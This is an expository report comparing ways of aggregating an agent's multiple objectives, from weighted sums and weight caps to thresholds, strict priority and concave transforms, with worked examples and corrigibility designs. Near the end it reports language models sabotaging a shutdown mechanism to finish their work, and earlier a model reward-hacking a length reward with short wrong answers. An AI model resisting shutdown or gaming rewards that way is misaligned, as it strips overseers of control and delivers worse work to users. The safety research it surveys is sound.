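# Concave, saturating and maximin aggregation of objectives compared with hard weight caps

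## How one goal crowds out another in a weighted sum

An agent with several objectives often has to choose between options that serve one objective well and another badly. An aggregation rule guides this choice by combining the scores on all the objectives into one number or ranking. The simplest rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for exploring such trade-offs, credits the method to Zadeh in 1963 and describes it as widely used. Its weakness is crowding out, in which the agent puts its effort into one objective and neglects or sacrifices others. An obvious remedy is a weight cap, a fixed upper limit on the weight of any one objective, though there are also several softer rules.

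### Scores, weights and Pareto-optimal options

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir with a power plant. Its operators want a lot of electricity, few irrigation shortfalls and a low risk of flooding. Any plan for the dam gates therefore has three scores, which together form its score vector. If one plan produces more power and another carries less flood risk, the two vectors alone do not determine which plan is better.

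Some comparisons need no aggregation rule. If two plans do equally well on irrigation and flooding but one produces more power, the operators can drop the other. An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. Most real problems have many Pareto-optimal options, and choosing among them requires knowing how much each objective matters.

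A weighted sum supplies that information as a list of weights. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the aggregate is

$$F(s) = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n.$$

Each weight is the amount that one unit of its score adds to the total. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight doubles every total.

### Ten hours and two objectives

The following example, invented for this report, illustrates the problem. An agent has ten hours to divide between objectives A and B. An hour on A yields 3 points of A, and an hour on B yields 1 point of B. Returns are constant, meaning the last hour on an objective yields as much as the first. If A gets $t$ hours, the score vector is $(3t, 10 - t)$.

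| Hours on A | Hours on B | Score vector (A, B) | Sum with a weight of 1 on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | (30, 0) | 30 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | (22.5, 2.5) | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | (15, 5) | 20 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | (7.5, 7.5) | 15 |
| 0 | 10 | (0, 10) | 10 |

Every row is Pareto-optimal, because the only way to get more of B is to take time from A. The Pareto test rules out only idle hours, so the aggregation rule determines which split the agent picks. With equal weights the sum is $3t + (10 - t) = 10 + 2t$, which rises with every hour spent on A, so the agent puts all ten hours into A and ends at (30, 0).

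Each hour moved from B to A takes 1 point from B and adds 3 to A. The tenth hour raises the weighted sum as much as the first, even though it leaves B with no points.

Changing the weights does not help much. The total is $10w_B + (3w_A - w_B)\,t$, a straight line in $t$, and a sloping straight line is always highest at one of its ends. All ten hours therefore go to A if $3w_A > w_B$ and to B if $3w_A < w_B$. If a designer who dislikes (30, 0) keeps A's weight at 1 and doubles B's from 1 to 2, the result does not change. Raising B's weight to 4 sends all ten hours to B and gives (0, 10). At a weight of exactly 3, every row of the table scores 30, so they all tie. A weight cap works by shifting the same ratio, so short of that exact tie it can only leave the result unchanged or move all the hours to the other objective. With more than two objectives, all the hours still go to whichever has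 the largest product of weight and hourly yield.

The ten-hour example, where the options tie only at a weight ratio of 3, illustrates a general result. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization* that for almost every choice of positive weights, all the best options have the same score vector. With two objectives, the exceptional weight ratios are at most countable, so a ratio picked at random will practically never be one of them. A designer who wants (15, 5) therefore cannot get it by tuning weights, which can at best make it tie with (30, 0).

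The corner result depends on constant returns. If each further hour on A yielded less than the one before, a weighted sum could settle on a mixture. But if compromises are inefficient, it can be impossible for a weighted sum to select them. Suppose that switching between A and B uses up two hours, so that an even split of the remaining eight gives (12, 4). This is still Pareto-optimal, since (30, 0) has less of B and (0, 10) has less of A. But (12, 4) beats (30, 0) only if B's weight is more than 4.5 times A's, and beats (0, 10) only if B's weight is less than twice A's, so no weights make it beat both. Specialists call such an option unsupported, and *ParetoChat* lists the failure to find unsupported options as the method's main gap when the available options are discrete or form an awkward shape.

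*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows the effect numerically by varying the weights step by step on two test problems. Where compromises were efficient, the weighted sum reached in-between options but covered them unevenly. Where compromises fell short of a straight mix of the extremes, the weighted sum jumped from one extreme to the other, while several other aggregation rules reached options in between.

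### Effective weight

An objective's effective weight explains all this. It is the partial derivative $\partial F / \partial s_i$, the rate at which the aggregate $F$ changes as that objective's score $s_i$ moves slightly from its current value and the other scores stay fixed.

In a weighted sum, the effective weight of objective $i$ is always $w_i$. One more point of B adds as much to the total at (30, 0), where B has nothing, as at (0, 10), where B has everything. It would add the same amount even if B's score could fall to minus 1,000. The rate of exchange between two objectives therefore stays the same however well or badly each is doing.

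In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) define a closely related quantity called sensitivity. It is the partial derivative of the human's true utility with respect to one attribute of the world, divided by the rate at which increasing that attribute uses up a scarce resource. In the ten-hour example with equal weights, a point of A takes a third of an hour and a point of B takes a whole hour, so the sensitivities are 3 and 1. In their model, with well-behaved utility and constraints, a state is the best available if all the sensitivities are equal and no resource is idle. In the weighted sum, the sensitivities stay at 3 and 1 however the hours are divided, so the agent keeps moving hours from B to A until B has none left.

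An aggregation rule can balance goals A and B at an intermediate point if it lowers A's effective weight as A's score rises, or raises B's as B's score falls. Concave, saturating and maximin rules all adjust effective weights in ways like these. A weight cap only limits how large a weight can be, and the weight stays constant as the scores change.

### Why designers of AI agents care

The worry entered AI safety partly through work on side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment may be indifferent to all the others, and so would accept major disruption for a tiny advantage on its task. Any aspect left out of the objective has an effective weight of zero. Including it may not be enough, because in the ten-hour example B has the same weight as A and still ends with nothing.

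Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the warning. In their model, the human cares about several attributes, the agent's objective mentions only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the agent's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an unmentioned attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and score higher. They also give conditions under which the human's total utility eventually drops below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall a long way. In their example, the designer of a content recommender values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Optimising any two of these first raises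 the designer's total utility and then lowers it.

Softer aggregation does not solve the problem of unmentioned attributes. The theorem covers any continuous objective that strictly increases in the attributes it mentions, so it applies to a sum of logarithms as much as to a plain sum. A better rule can at best protect objectives that someone has written down.

Measures can also be wrong. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that early in training a high score goes along with real quality. Stronger optimisation then pushes the system towards unusual outputs of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. A weighted sum with a corner solution is about the worst arrangement for this problem, because the agent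 pushes one measure as far as its resources allow.

How much harm follows is disputed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) concede that most examples of such exploitation in the earlier literature are benign and that designers can typically correct the objective afterwards. They then prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective defined over outcomes will tend to produce catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. The result concerns a model, and how well it applies to real systems depends on whether they meet those conditions. It does suggest that the mostly benign examples so far are weak evidence that more capable systems will be safe.

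A weight sets an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that make up for losing one unit of another, and for many human values nobody has an agreed figure. Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice, in which engineers guess at weights, watch what the agent does and adjust until the behaviour looks acceptable. They call this a semi-blind process that leaves decisions about values to engineers. They also note that outcomes need not change in proportion to weights, so doubling the reward for power output will not in general double the power. The ten-hour example is an extreme case, in which doubling a weight changed nothing and quadrupling it completely reversed the outcome.

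Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that moral and legal systems all contain several objectives, and that there may be no objectively correct way to convert these into a common currency. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from numerical rewards which actions to take.) They see a safety advantage in giving an agent many objectives, because each one can act as a safety objective against the rest. An agent told only to maximise happiness might lock people in a comfortable cage, but a separate objective for human autonomy would count against that plan.

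The three researchers apply the same reasoning to Goodhart's law. If the measures are only loosely correlated and the aggregation rule stops any one of them from dominating, then no single measure is optimized too hard, and each may remain a reasonable guide to what it stands for. The idea is plausible, but the researchers admit that they did not test it directly. Their experiments, in small simulated gridworlds, dealt with other questions.

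Later evidence suggests that the second condition matters most. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, then added a second reward for answers under 200 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). When the two rewards were simply added together, Qwen3-4B learned to give answers of about nine tokens, most of them wrong. It solved 22% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 63% for the same model trained on correctness alone. The model had learned to satisfy the easier measure at the expense of the other. This does not refute Smith and his co-authors, since plain addition does nothing to stop one measure from dominating, but it shows that adding measures is not enough to prevent the problem. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*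 (2026) compared a range of aggregation methods for language models and likewise reports that the objectives persistently failed to improve together.

Smith and colleagues note that the scores need calibrating so that one objective does not dominate through its units alone, and that more objectives can combine in more ways, which may make the agent harder to predict. A reader commenting on their essay added that any fixed rule applied to a score vector still produces one number, so the agent has a single objective with a more complicated formula. That seems right as far as the agent's choices go, so the main question is which formula to use.

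### The competing rules

There are five positions on how to combine objectives. The first sets fixed limits by capping each weight, requiring an objective to reach a threshold before others count, or giving some objectives strict priority, so that no gain in a lower-priority objective can make up for a loss in a higher one. The second still adds the scores but first applies a concave transform to each, so that each further unit counts for no more than the last and usually for less. The third, the Nash product, multiplies the scores, each measured from a chosen zero point, so one score near zero pulls the whole product down. The fourth, maximin, ranks options by the score of the worst-served objective alone, and soft-min is a smooth version in which low scores count most but all scores count somewhat. The fifth, CVaR across objectives, borrows conditional value at risk from finance and averages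 the scores of the worst-served fraction of the objectives, such as the lowest fifth.

We can compare these rules by whether they protect neglected objectives, how predictably they do so, and how much the other objectives lose. In the ten-hour example, at least the loss is easy to calculate, since A loses 3 points for every point B gains.

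## The case for fixed limits: capped weights, thresholds and strict priority

A fixed limit is a number or a ranking that people settle before the agent acts, which is most of its appeal. An engineer, a regulator or a customer can read "at least 5 points of B", argue about whether 5 is enough, and later check whether B reached 5. A limit stated in an objective's own units makes the value judgement visible to other people, unlike the semi-blind tuning of weights that Hayes and colleagues criticised, but it does not make the judgement easier.

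Fixed limits can also keep the computation simple. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that plan a route across a map while keeping down several costs, such as path length and closeness to obstacles. If the planner adds the costs with fixed weights, it can find the best route in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the map's size. The alternative, roughly equivalent to maximin for scores, is to minimize the weighted maximum by picking the route whose largest weighted cost is smallest. That problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A planner with capped weights still uses a weighted sum, so the fast algorithms still work. This advantage is limited to discrete maps, because in continuous spaces the weighted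 maximum is not fundamentally harder. Even on discrete maps, the paper's search method runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier weighted-maximum planners at comparable quality.

Some fixed limits come with proofs as well. Which ones do depends on what exactly the designer fixes.

### Four devices on the ten-hour example

The term "fixed limit" covers four different devices, and the invented ten-hour example shows how they differ. In that example, spending $t$ hours on A gives the score vector $(3t, 10 - t)$, and equal weights lead to (30, 0).

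The first device is a weight cap. Suppose the two weights add up to 1 and the designer caps A's weight at 0.6. Equal weights of 0.5 already satisfy the cap, so it has no effect. If A's weight had been 0.9, the cap would cut it to 0.6 and leave 0.4 for B. All ten hours would still go to A, because they move to B only when B's weight is more than three times A's. Only a cap below 0.25 changes the result, and it sends all ten hours to B.

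Clipping a score means counting it only up to a fixed level. Suppose A counts up to 12 points and the weights are equal. Each of the first four hours spent on A raises A by 3 points and lowers B by 1. A fifth hour would lower B again without adding to A's counted score, so the agent stops at (12, 6). Clipping is the most abrupt saturating transform, since A's effective weight is constant up to 12 points and zero above. The exact weights hardly matter, because any positive weight for B below three times A's leads to the same result.

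With a threshold of 5 for B, the agent reserves five hours for B and gives the rest to A, ending at (15, 5). This is the compromise that no choice of weights could single out. With a threshold of 12, no division of the hours works, because B can reach at most 10. The rule then gives no answer unless it includes a fallback, such as getting as close to 12 as possible, which leads to (0, 10).

Strict priority for B over A also gives (0, 10), since even the last point of B outranks any amount of A.

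| Device | Setting | Resulting score vector (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cap | A's weight at most 0.6 | (30, 0), as without a cap |
| Weight cap | A's weight at most 0.2 | (0, 10) |
| Clipped score | A counts up to 12 | (12, 6) |
| Threshold | At least 5 of B | (15, 5) |
| Threshold | At least 12 of B | None |
| Strict priority | B before A | (0, 10) |
| Strict priority | A before B | (30, 0) |

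A weight cap limits the rate at which an agent trades one objective for another, but not how many trades it makes or what outcome it reaches. With A's weight at 0.6 and B's at 0.4, a point of A counts for 1.5 points of B, however many trades the agent has already made.

Clips and thresholds both act on outcomes, but on different ones. With ten hours, clipping A at 15 gives (15, 5), the same result as a threshold of 5 for B. With twenty hours, the clip gives (15, 15) and the threshold gives (45, 5). With only six, the clip gives (15, 1) and the threshold gives (3, 5). The clip leaves B only the time that remains after A reaches its ceiling, so a designer who wants a minimum for B should specify it directly.

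### Meeting a threshold during training

A learning agent cannot reserve five hours for B, because it does not know in advance which behaviour will meet the threshold. The usual approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the threshold into an extra term in a weighted sum. It raises the term's weight while the agent falls short of the threshold and lowers it when the agent exceeds the threshold. In the ten-hour example, the weight for B approaches 3, the tie point, where even a tiny change in the weight moves all the hours to one objective.

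Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn of instability for a more general reason, which is that the weights and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) change at the same time, and a misstep in either can make training diverge. Their method has no such weights. At each step it searches for the smallest policy change that improves every objective by a set amount and satisfies every threshold. If the current policy violates a threshold, the updates leave out the other objectives until the violation is gone, so the threshold temporarily has strict priority.

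They report that the method satisfied the constraints on all their test tasks. They also prove that a slightly modified version converges to a policy that meets every threshold and is Pareto-optimal among the policies that do. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and assumes that some policy meets every threshold with a margin to spare. A threshold of 12 for B violates that assumption, as does a threshold of exactly 10, because the agent can reach 10 but not exceed it.

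### Compromises that no weights can reach

Weighted sums can also fail to select inefficient compromises, as they did when switching between A and B used up two hours, and a cap cannot fix this. In another invented example, the only three options have the score vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and all three are Pareto-optimal. If the weights add up to 1, (4, 4) always totals 4, but one of the extremes totals at least 5 because the larger weight is at least 0.5. No weights select (4, 4), and a cap only restricts which weights are allowed.

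Van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming*, use the vectors (5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 5) to illustrate the reason. A half-and-half mixture of the extremes gives (3, 3), which beats (2, 2) on both counts. In the example above the same mixture gives (5, 5). A weighted sum can select only options that no mixture beats in this way. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) restates the point for learning agents: a sweep through all the weights recovers only points on the convex hull, the outer boundary of what mixtures of policies can achieve on average. (Tossing a coin between the extremes is a fair substitute for a compromise only if averages are what matter.)

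Clipping does select the compromise, (4, 4). If both scores count only up to 4, the compromise totals 8 and each extreme totals 4. Any common clip below 8 has the same effect. A threshold of 3 on each objective leaves (4, 4) as the only acceptable option, whereas strict priority always picks an extreme.

In other problems the gap disappears. Van Rossum and Dollevoet prove that when the available options form a region with flat sides, as in the ten-hour example, every Pareto-optimal option maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. The same holds when each person receives at most one indivisible object. However, the weights may have to be enormous, so a cap could still rule out some Pareto-optimal options.

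Their construction has $n$ people and $n$ objects. Person 1 values object 1 at 1 and the other objects at nothing. Everyone else values their own object at 1, the previous person's object at $n$, and the rest at nothing. If all keep their own objects, each gets 1, and this equal matching is Pareto-optimal. For a weighted sum to select it, the equal matching must do at least as well as a swap in which person $k$ trades objects with person $k-1$. Person $k$ gains $n - 1$ from the swap and person $k-1$ loses 1, so the weights must satisfy $w_{k-1} \geq (n-1)\,w_k$. Chaining these inequalities together gives

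$$\frac{w_1}{w_n} \geq (n-1)^{n-1}.$$

With ten people, the equal matching requires the first person's weight to be at least $9^9$ (about 387 million) times the last person's. Any cap that keeps the ratio lower excludes that matching.

A cap of 0.6 is too low even with only three people (this calculation is an added illustration). The equal matching must then also do at least as well as an arrangement that gives person 1 nothing and the other two people 3 each. Because the weights add up to 1, this means $1 \geq 3(1 - w_1)$, so person 1 needs a weight of at least two-thirds.

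One could reasonably defend the cap for excluding this matching, which yields 10 points in total for ten people when another arrangement yields 90. One could also reasonably think equality is worth the loss. This weakens the argument that caps are transparent, because nobody who reads "no weight above 0.6" would guess that the rule favors one view over the other.

Van Rossum and Dollevoet cap weights in their experiments, partly because a solver can use very large ones to exploit its numerical tolerance. They searched for the Pareto-optimal allocation with the greatest total welfare, a figure separate from the recipients' own payoffs, and the software set supporting weights up to a limit. With ten people and ten items, the best totals found under caps of 5, 10 and 20 were 66, 67 and 69, and 69 is the true optimum. With ten people and 50 items, caps of 25, 50 and 100 all gave 224, short of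 the optimum of 233. On some of the largest problems, the capped search did better within its ten minutes than a specialised method, reaching 31,145 against 30,629 with 75 people and 750 items. In problems of this kind, a generous cap often reduces the total welfare found only slightly. But the weights here only guide the search, and no agent acts on them.

A brief search found no experiment that trains an agent under a literal weight cap and measures what happens to the neglected objectives, although such work may exist. Without one, the case for capping an agent's weights rests on argument alone. The nearest match was *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), whose method adjusts the weights of several rewards during training. A bounded ratio keeps any weight from collapsing to zero or jumping to one within a single update, but it sets no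 ceiling on the weight. The method also gives more weight to objectives with more influence on the update, which is close to the opposite of a cap.

Kalavadia and colleagues bound how much worse minimizing a weighted sum can be than minimizing a weighted maximum, measured by the largest weighted cost. Suppose there are $n$ non-negative costs and both rules use the same weights. Let option A minimize the weighted sum and option B minimize the weighted maximum. Then A's largest weighted cost is at most $n$ times B's. The proof uses the fact that a sum of $n$ non-negative costs is at least as large as the largest of them and at most $n$ times as large. A's largest weighted cost is therefore no more than A's weighted sum, which is no more than B's because A minimizes the sum. B's weighted sum is in turn at most $n$ times B's largest weighted cost.

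With two objectives the bound is 2, and simple cases come close to it. If the options have costs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5.1, 5.1), minimizing any weighted sum selects one of the extremes, and with equal weights the largest cost is nearly twice that of the compromise. Choosing other weights does not lower the bound. No such bound exists for scores that the agent tries to raise. If the options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), maximizing any weighted sum leaves one objective at 0, while the compromise gives it 4, so no constant factor can bound the loss.

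### When one objective should dominate

Crowding out is sometimes desirable. Many people who work on AI safety want the goal of staying under human control to override the task whenever the two conflict. For that purpose, the designer needs a floor on the safety goal's weight, not a ceiling.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes such a floor, known as an ethical embedding. The task has a weight of 1, and the ethical objective gets the smallest weight that guarantees every optimal policy does as well as possible ethically. If B were the ethical objective in the ten-hour example, its weight would have to be just above 3, and the agent would end at (0, 10). B would then have more than 75% of the total weight, so a cap of 0.6 on B would make the guarantee impossible.

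Finding the smallest sufficient penalties is harder with several ranked rules. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to find them for a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to market. The designer ranks norms such as "avoid dangerous areas". An algorithm computes the results of every policy that would be optimal under some set of positive weights and identifies the one that best respects the ranking. It then solves for the penalties with the smallest total that make this policy optimal. Neufeld et al. prove that every optimal policy under these penalties minimises violations of the top norm first, then violations of the next norm as far as the first allows.

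The merchant's highest duty was to reach the market before sundown, and avoiding danger came second. On a scale where the merchant's ordinary gains have a weight of 1, the computed penalties were 15.5 for missing sundown and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. When the danger norm was paired with a different norm, its penalty was only 2.9. The size of a penalty depends on what it has to outweigh, so an auditor who read the weights as a ranking would put the merchant's duties in the wrong order. Strict priority is a better public statement of policy than numerical weights because the ranking is easy to read. The 57.5 is also about 78% of the total weight, so a cap of 0.6 on any one weight's share would rule out the computed solution.

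In the same experiments, a safety objective kept the merchant from completing its task. When avoiding danger was the only norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With the sundown norm ranked above it, the merchant crossed the one dangerous area on the way to market and avoided a second, even though the route through it offered more resources. Computing the two penalties took about two and a half hours on one processor core, and Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the computational load is heavy. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of states.

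Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies ordered weights to corrigibility, which means staying open to correction and shutdown. The agent maximises $\alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$. The five terms reward deference to a human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. The weights fall from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and must satisfy three gap conditions:

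$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + M\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + M\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2M}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here $M$ is an upper bound on the size of the task's utility, and $c_{\min}$ is a constant in $[-1, 0)$. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game with an off switch, the best policy always waits for human approval when it can. It also leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and it pursues the task only within those limits.

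The bound $M$ makes this possible, because a finite weight on deference can always outweigh a task whose value never exceeds $M$. With $M = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -1$, for example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet all the conditions. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper.) Deference then has 35% of the total weight, so a cap of 0.6 would not affect it. If $c_{\min}$ is $-0.01$, the low-impact weight must be more than 200 times the task's. A cap on the task's weight would help to preserve such gaps, but a cap on how far any weight may exceed another could prevent them.

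Nayebi also allows for agents that learn the five terms imperfectly. In the one-round game the probability of a safety failure is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

The control error $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and the model error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest mistake in its estimate of the total. The factor $C$ shrinks as the weights satisfy the gap conditions by a wider margin. For the illustrative weights, $C$ is about 2.3, so a combined error of 0.1 allows a failure probability of up to 23%. Multiplying every weight by ten would not help, because the errors would grow tenfold too.

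The version for many rounds has a condition that is much harder to meet. It requires each of three safety margins, which measure how far the weights clear the gaps, to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + M\alpha_5),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. The smallest margin is always less than $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is always more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, whatever weights the designer picks. An agent with such a steep discount barely plans ahead, and designers usually set $\gamma$ close to 1. As stated, then, the many-round guarantee does not reach the agents that most need it.

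Separate terms help an auditor, who can test truthfulness or access to the switch on its own, and Nayebi calls the design auditable. But an auditor who can read the weights still can't be sure what an agent will do. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. A randomised algorithm can check this efficiently over a limited number of steps.

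### When finite weights are not enough

If the value of tasks can add up without limit, no finite weight on shutdown will always outweigh it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a human's instruction to shut down should outweigh any number of completed tasks, which would require an infinite weight. But an infinite weight would make the agent useless, because adding a good or a bad result to infinity gives the same total. They therefore replace the sum with strict priority, in which the agent first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean. With ordinary numbers, enough small amounts eventually exceed any large one, but here no amount of task value can exceed the value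 of compliance.

Nayebi's finite gaps are compatible with this argument for infinite ones, because only Nayebi's result assumes that the task's value has a ceiling. A designer can impose a ceiling by clipping the task's value. The objectives can then still be combined in a weighted sum, but the agent will be indifferent between any two results whose value is above the ceiling.

Strict priority can also paralyse an agent. Benavoli and colleagues describe an agent that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and so might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case, because the instruction is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

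Under strict priority, lower objectives count only when options tie on the top one, and estimated scores rarely tie exactly, so the lower objectives hardly ever count. A threshold avoids this by ending the priority once the top objective reaches a set level. In the ten-hour example, strict priority for B means the tenth hour goes to B's tenth point however much A could gain from it, while a threshold of 5 frees five hours.

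An agent may also fail to follow a ranking that has been written down. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which the developer writes and which is supposed to take priority over the user's text. Benavoli and colleagues leave to future research the question of how to build strict priority into a working system.

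## The case for diminishing returns on each objective

Clipping A at 12 points makes its twelfth point count in full and its thirteenth count for nothing. A concave transform can make the same change gradually. The agent still adds up its objectives, but it first passes each score through a curve $u$:

$$F(s) = w_1\,u(s_1) + w_2\,u(s_2) + \dots + w_n\,u(s_n).$$

The effective weight of objective $i$ is now $w_i\,u'(s_i)$, its fixed weight times the slope of the curve at its current score. Because the curve flattens as the score rises, an objective loses effective weight as it improves. In the ten-hour example, an hour on A still yields three times as many points as an hour on B, but the agent stops favouring A once A's effective weight has dropped to a third of B's. (The figures for A and B below are again invented illustrations.)

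### Targets and open-ended goods

The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas has argued for such curves, both alone and with Smith and Klassert, drawing on biology and economics. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) distinguishes two kinds of objective. Some have a target range. An animal needs food, but too much harms it, and no amount of food makes up for thirst. Living things keep such quantities in range through a process called homeostasis. Other objectives, such as money, have no natural upper limit, but each further unit brings less benefit than the last. Pihlakas suggests that the final goals of living things are typically homeostatic, while diminishing returns suit open-ended goals that serve as means to something else.

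Both kinds have concave curves, but only the homeostatic curve turns down again. In the essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas proposes penalising the squared distance of each score from a target $T_i$, also called a setpoint:

$$F(s) = -\sum_i w_i\,(T_i - s_i)^2.$$

The effective weight is $2w_i(T_i - s_i)$. It is positive when the score $s_i$ is below the target $T_i$, zero at the target and negative above it, so an agent that has overshot will work to bring the score back down. With an open-ended objective, by contrast, raising the score always adds value.

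Suppose A has a target of 12, B has a target of 8 and the weights are equal. Meeting both targets takes twelve hours, so with ten hours the agent falls short on each, ending at (11.4, 6.2). With twenty hours, it reaches (12, 8) and leaves eight hours unused. If both objectives are instead open-ended and logarithmic, the agent uses all twenty hours and ends at (30, 10).

Pihlakas sees an agent's idle time as a safety advantage. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips makes about 100 and stops, provided its other objectives are also in range. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction easily, because once it has met its targets it has little reason to resist new ones. That argument is weaker for an agent still short of a target, which would lose something if people switched it off.

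When several objectives compete, diminishing returns favour working on the most neglected one, unless improving it is very slow. Pihlakas compares this with two extreme cases from economics. Perfect substitutes can replace each other at a fixed rate, which is how a weighted sum treats all objectives. Perfect complements are like left and right shoes, where a second right shoe is almost worthless without a second left one. Most of the goods Pihlakas considers fall in between, and people generally prefer a moderate amount of each to a lot of one and little of another.

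Other researchers have built homeostatic agents. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), each simulated agent has several internal levels with setpoints, and standing where one resource is plentiful restores one level while the others run down. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) in effect uses the negative square, since it measures an agent's need as the square of its energy level's distance from zero. One of its agents can either eat the food it finds or pass it to a partner.

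### The main transforms

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) sets out several transforms for an agent that should avoid large losses on any objective without ignoring gains. The table lists them alongside some standard curves. The third column gives the effective weight when the fixed weight is 1, and the last column gives the resulting scores on A and B with ten hours.

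| Transform | $u(x)$ | Effective weight | Ten-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | $1$ | (30, 0) |
| Logarithm | $\ln x$ | $1/x$ | (15, 5) |
| Shifted logarithm | $\ln(1+x)$ | $1/(1+x)$ | (16, 4.7) |
| Power family | $x^{1-a}/(1-a)$ | $x^{-a}$ | Depends on $a$ |
| ELA | $1-e^{-x}$ | $e^{-x}$ | (8.3, 7.2) |
| LELA | $x+1-e^{-x}$ | $1+e^{-x}$ | (30, 0) |
| Negative square | $-x^2$, for $x \le 0$ | $-2x$ | Does not apply |
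| SFELLA | $\ln(1+x)$ for $x>0$, otherwise $1-e^{-x}$ | $1/(1+x)$ for $x>0$, otherwise $e^{-x}$ | (16, 4.7) |

Summing the plain logarithms of scores ranks options the same way as multiplying the scores, and a sum of ELA terms is a kind of soft-min. SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion, uses the shifted logarithm for gains and ELA's curve for losses. The two curves meet at zero, where both have a slope of 1. The effective weight falls slowly as the score rises above zero, reaching 0.1 at a score of 9. It grows exponentially as the score drops below zero, reaching about 20 at −3.

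A concave curve such as LELA doesn't always prevent one objective from crowding out another. A's effective weight never drops below 1, and B's is only 2 when B has nothing. Since an hour on A yields three times as many points as an hour on B, every hour goes to A. B would get an hour only if its effective weight exceeded 3, which happens only if B falls below about −0.69. LELA would protect B from further loss below that point, but it still lets B stay at zero.

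The negative square has a different weakness. Smith and colleagues use it in a rule called SEBA, which adds untransformed performance scores and subtracts the square of each safety violation. The effective weight of safety is zero when there is no violation, so the first small violation barely lowers the score. If each unit of violation adds $k$ units of performance, the total $kd - d^2$ is highest at a violation of $d = k/2$, so some violation always scores better than none. One of the states that Smith and colleagues use to illustrate SEBA offers just such a trade, with a large gain in performance for a slight breach of safety.

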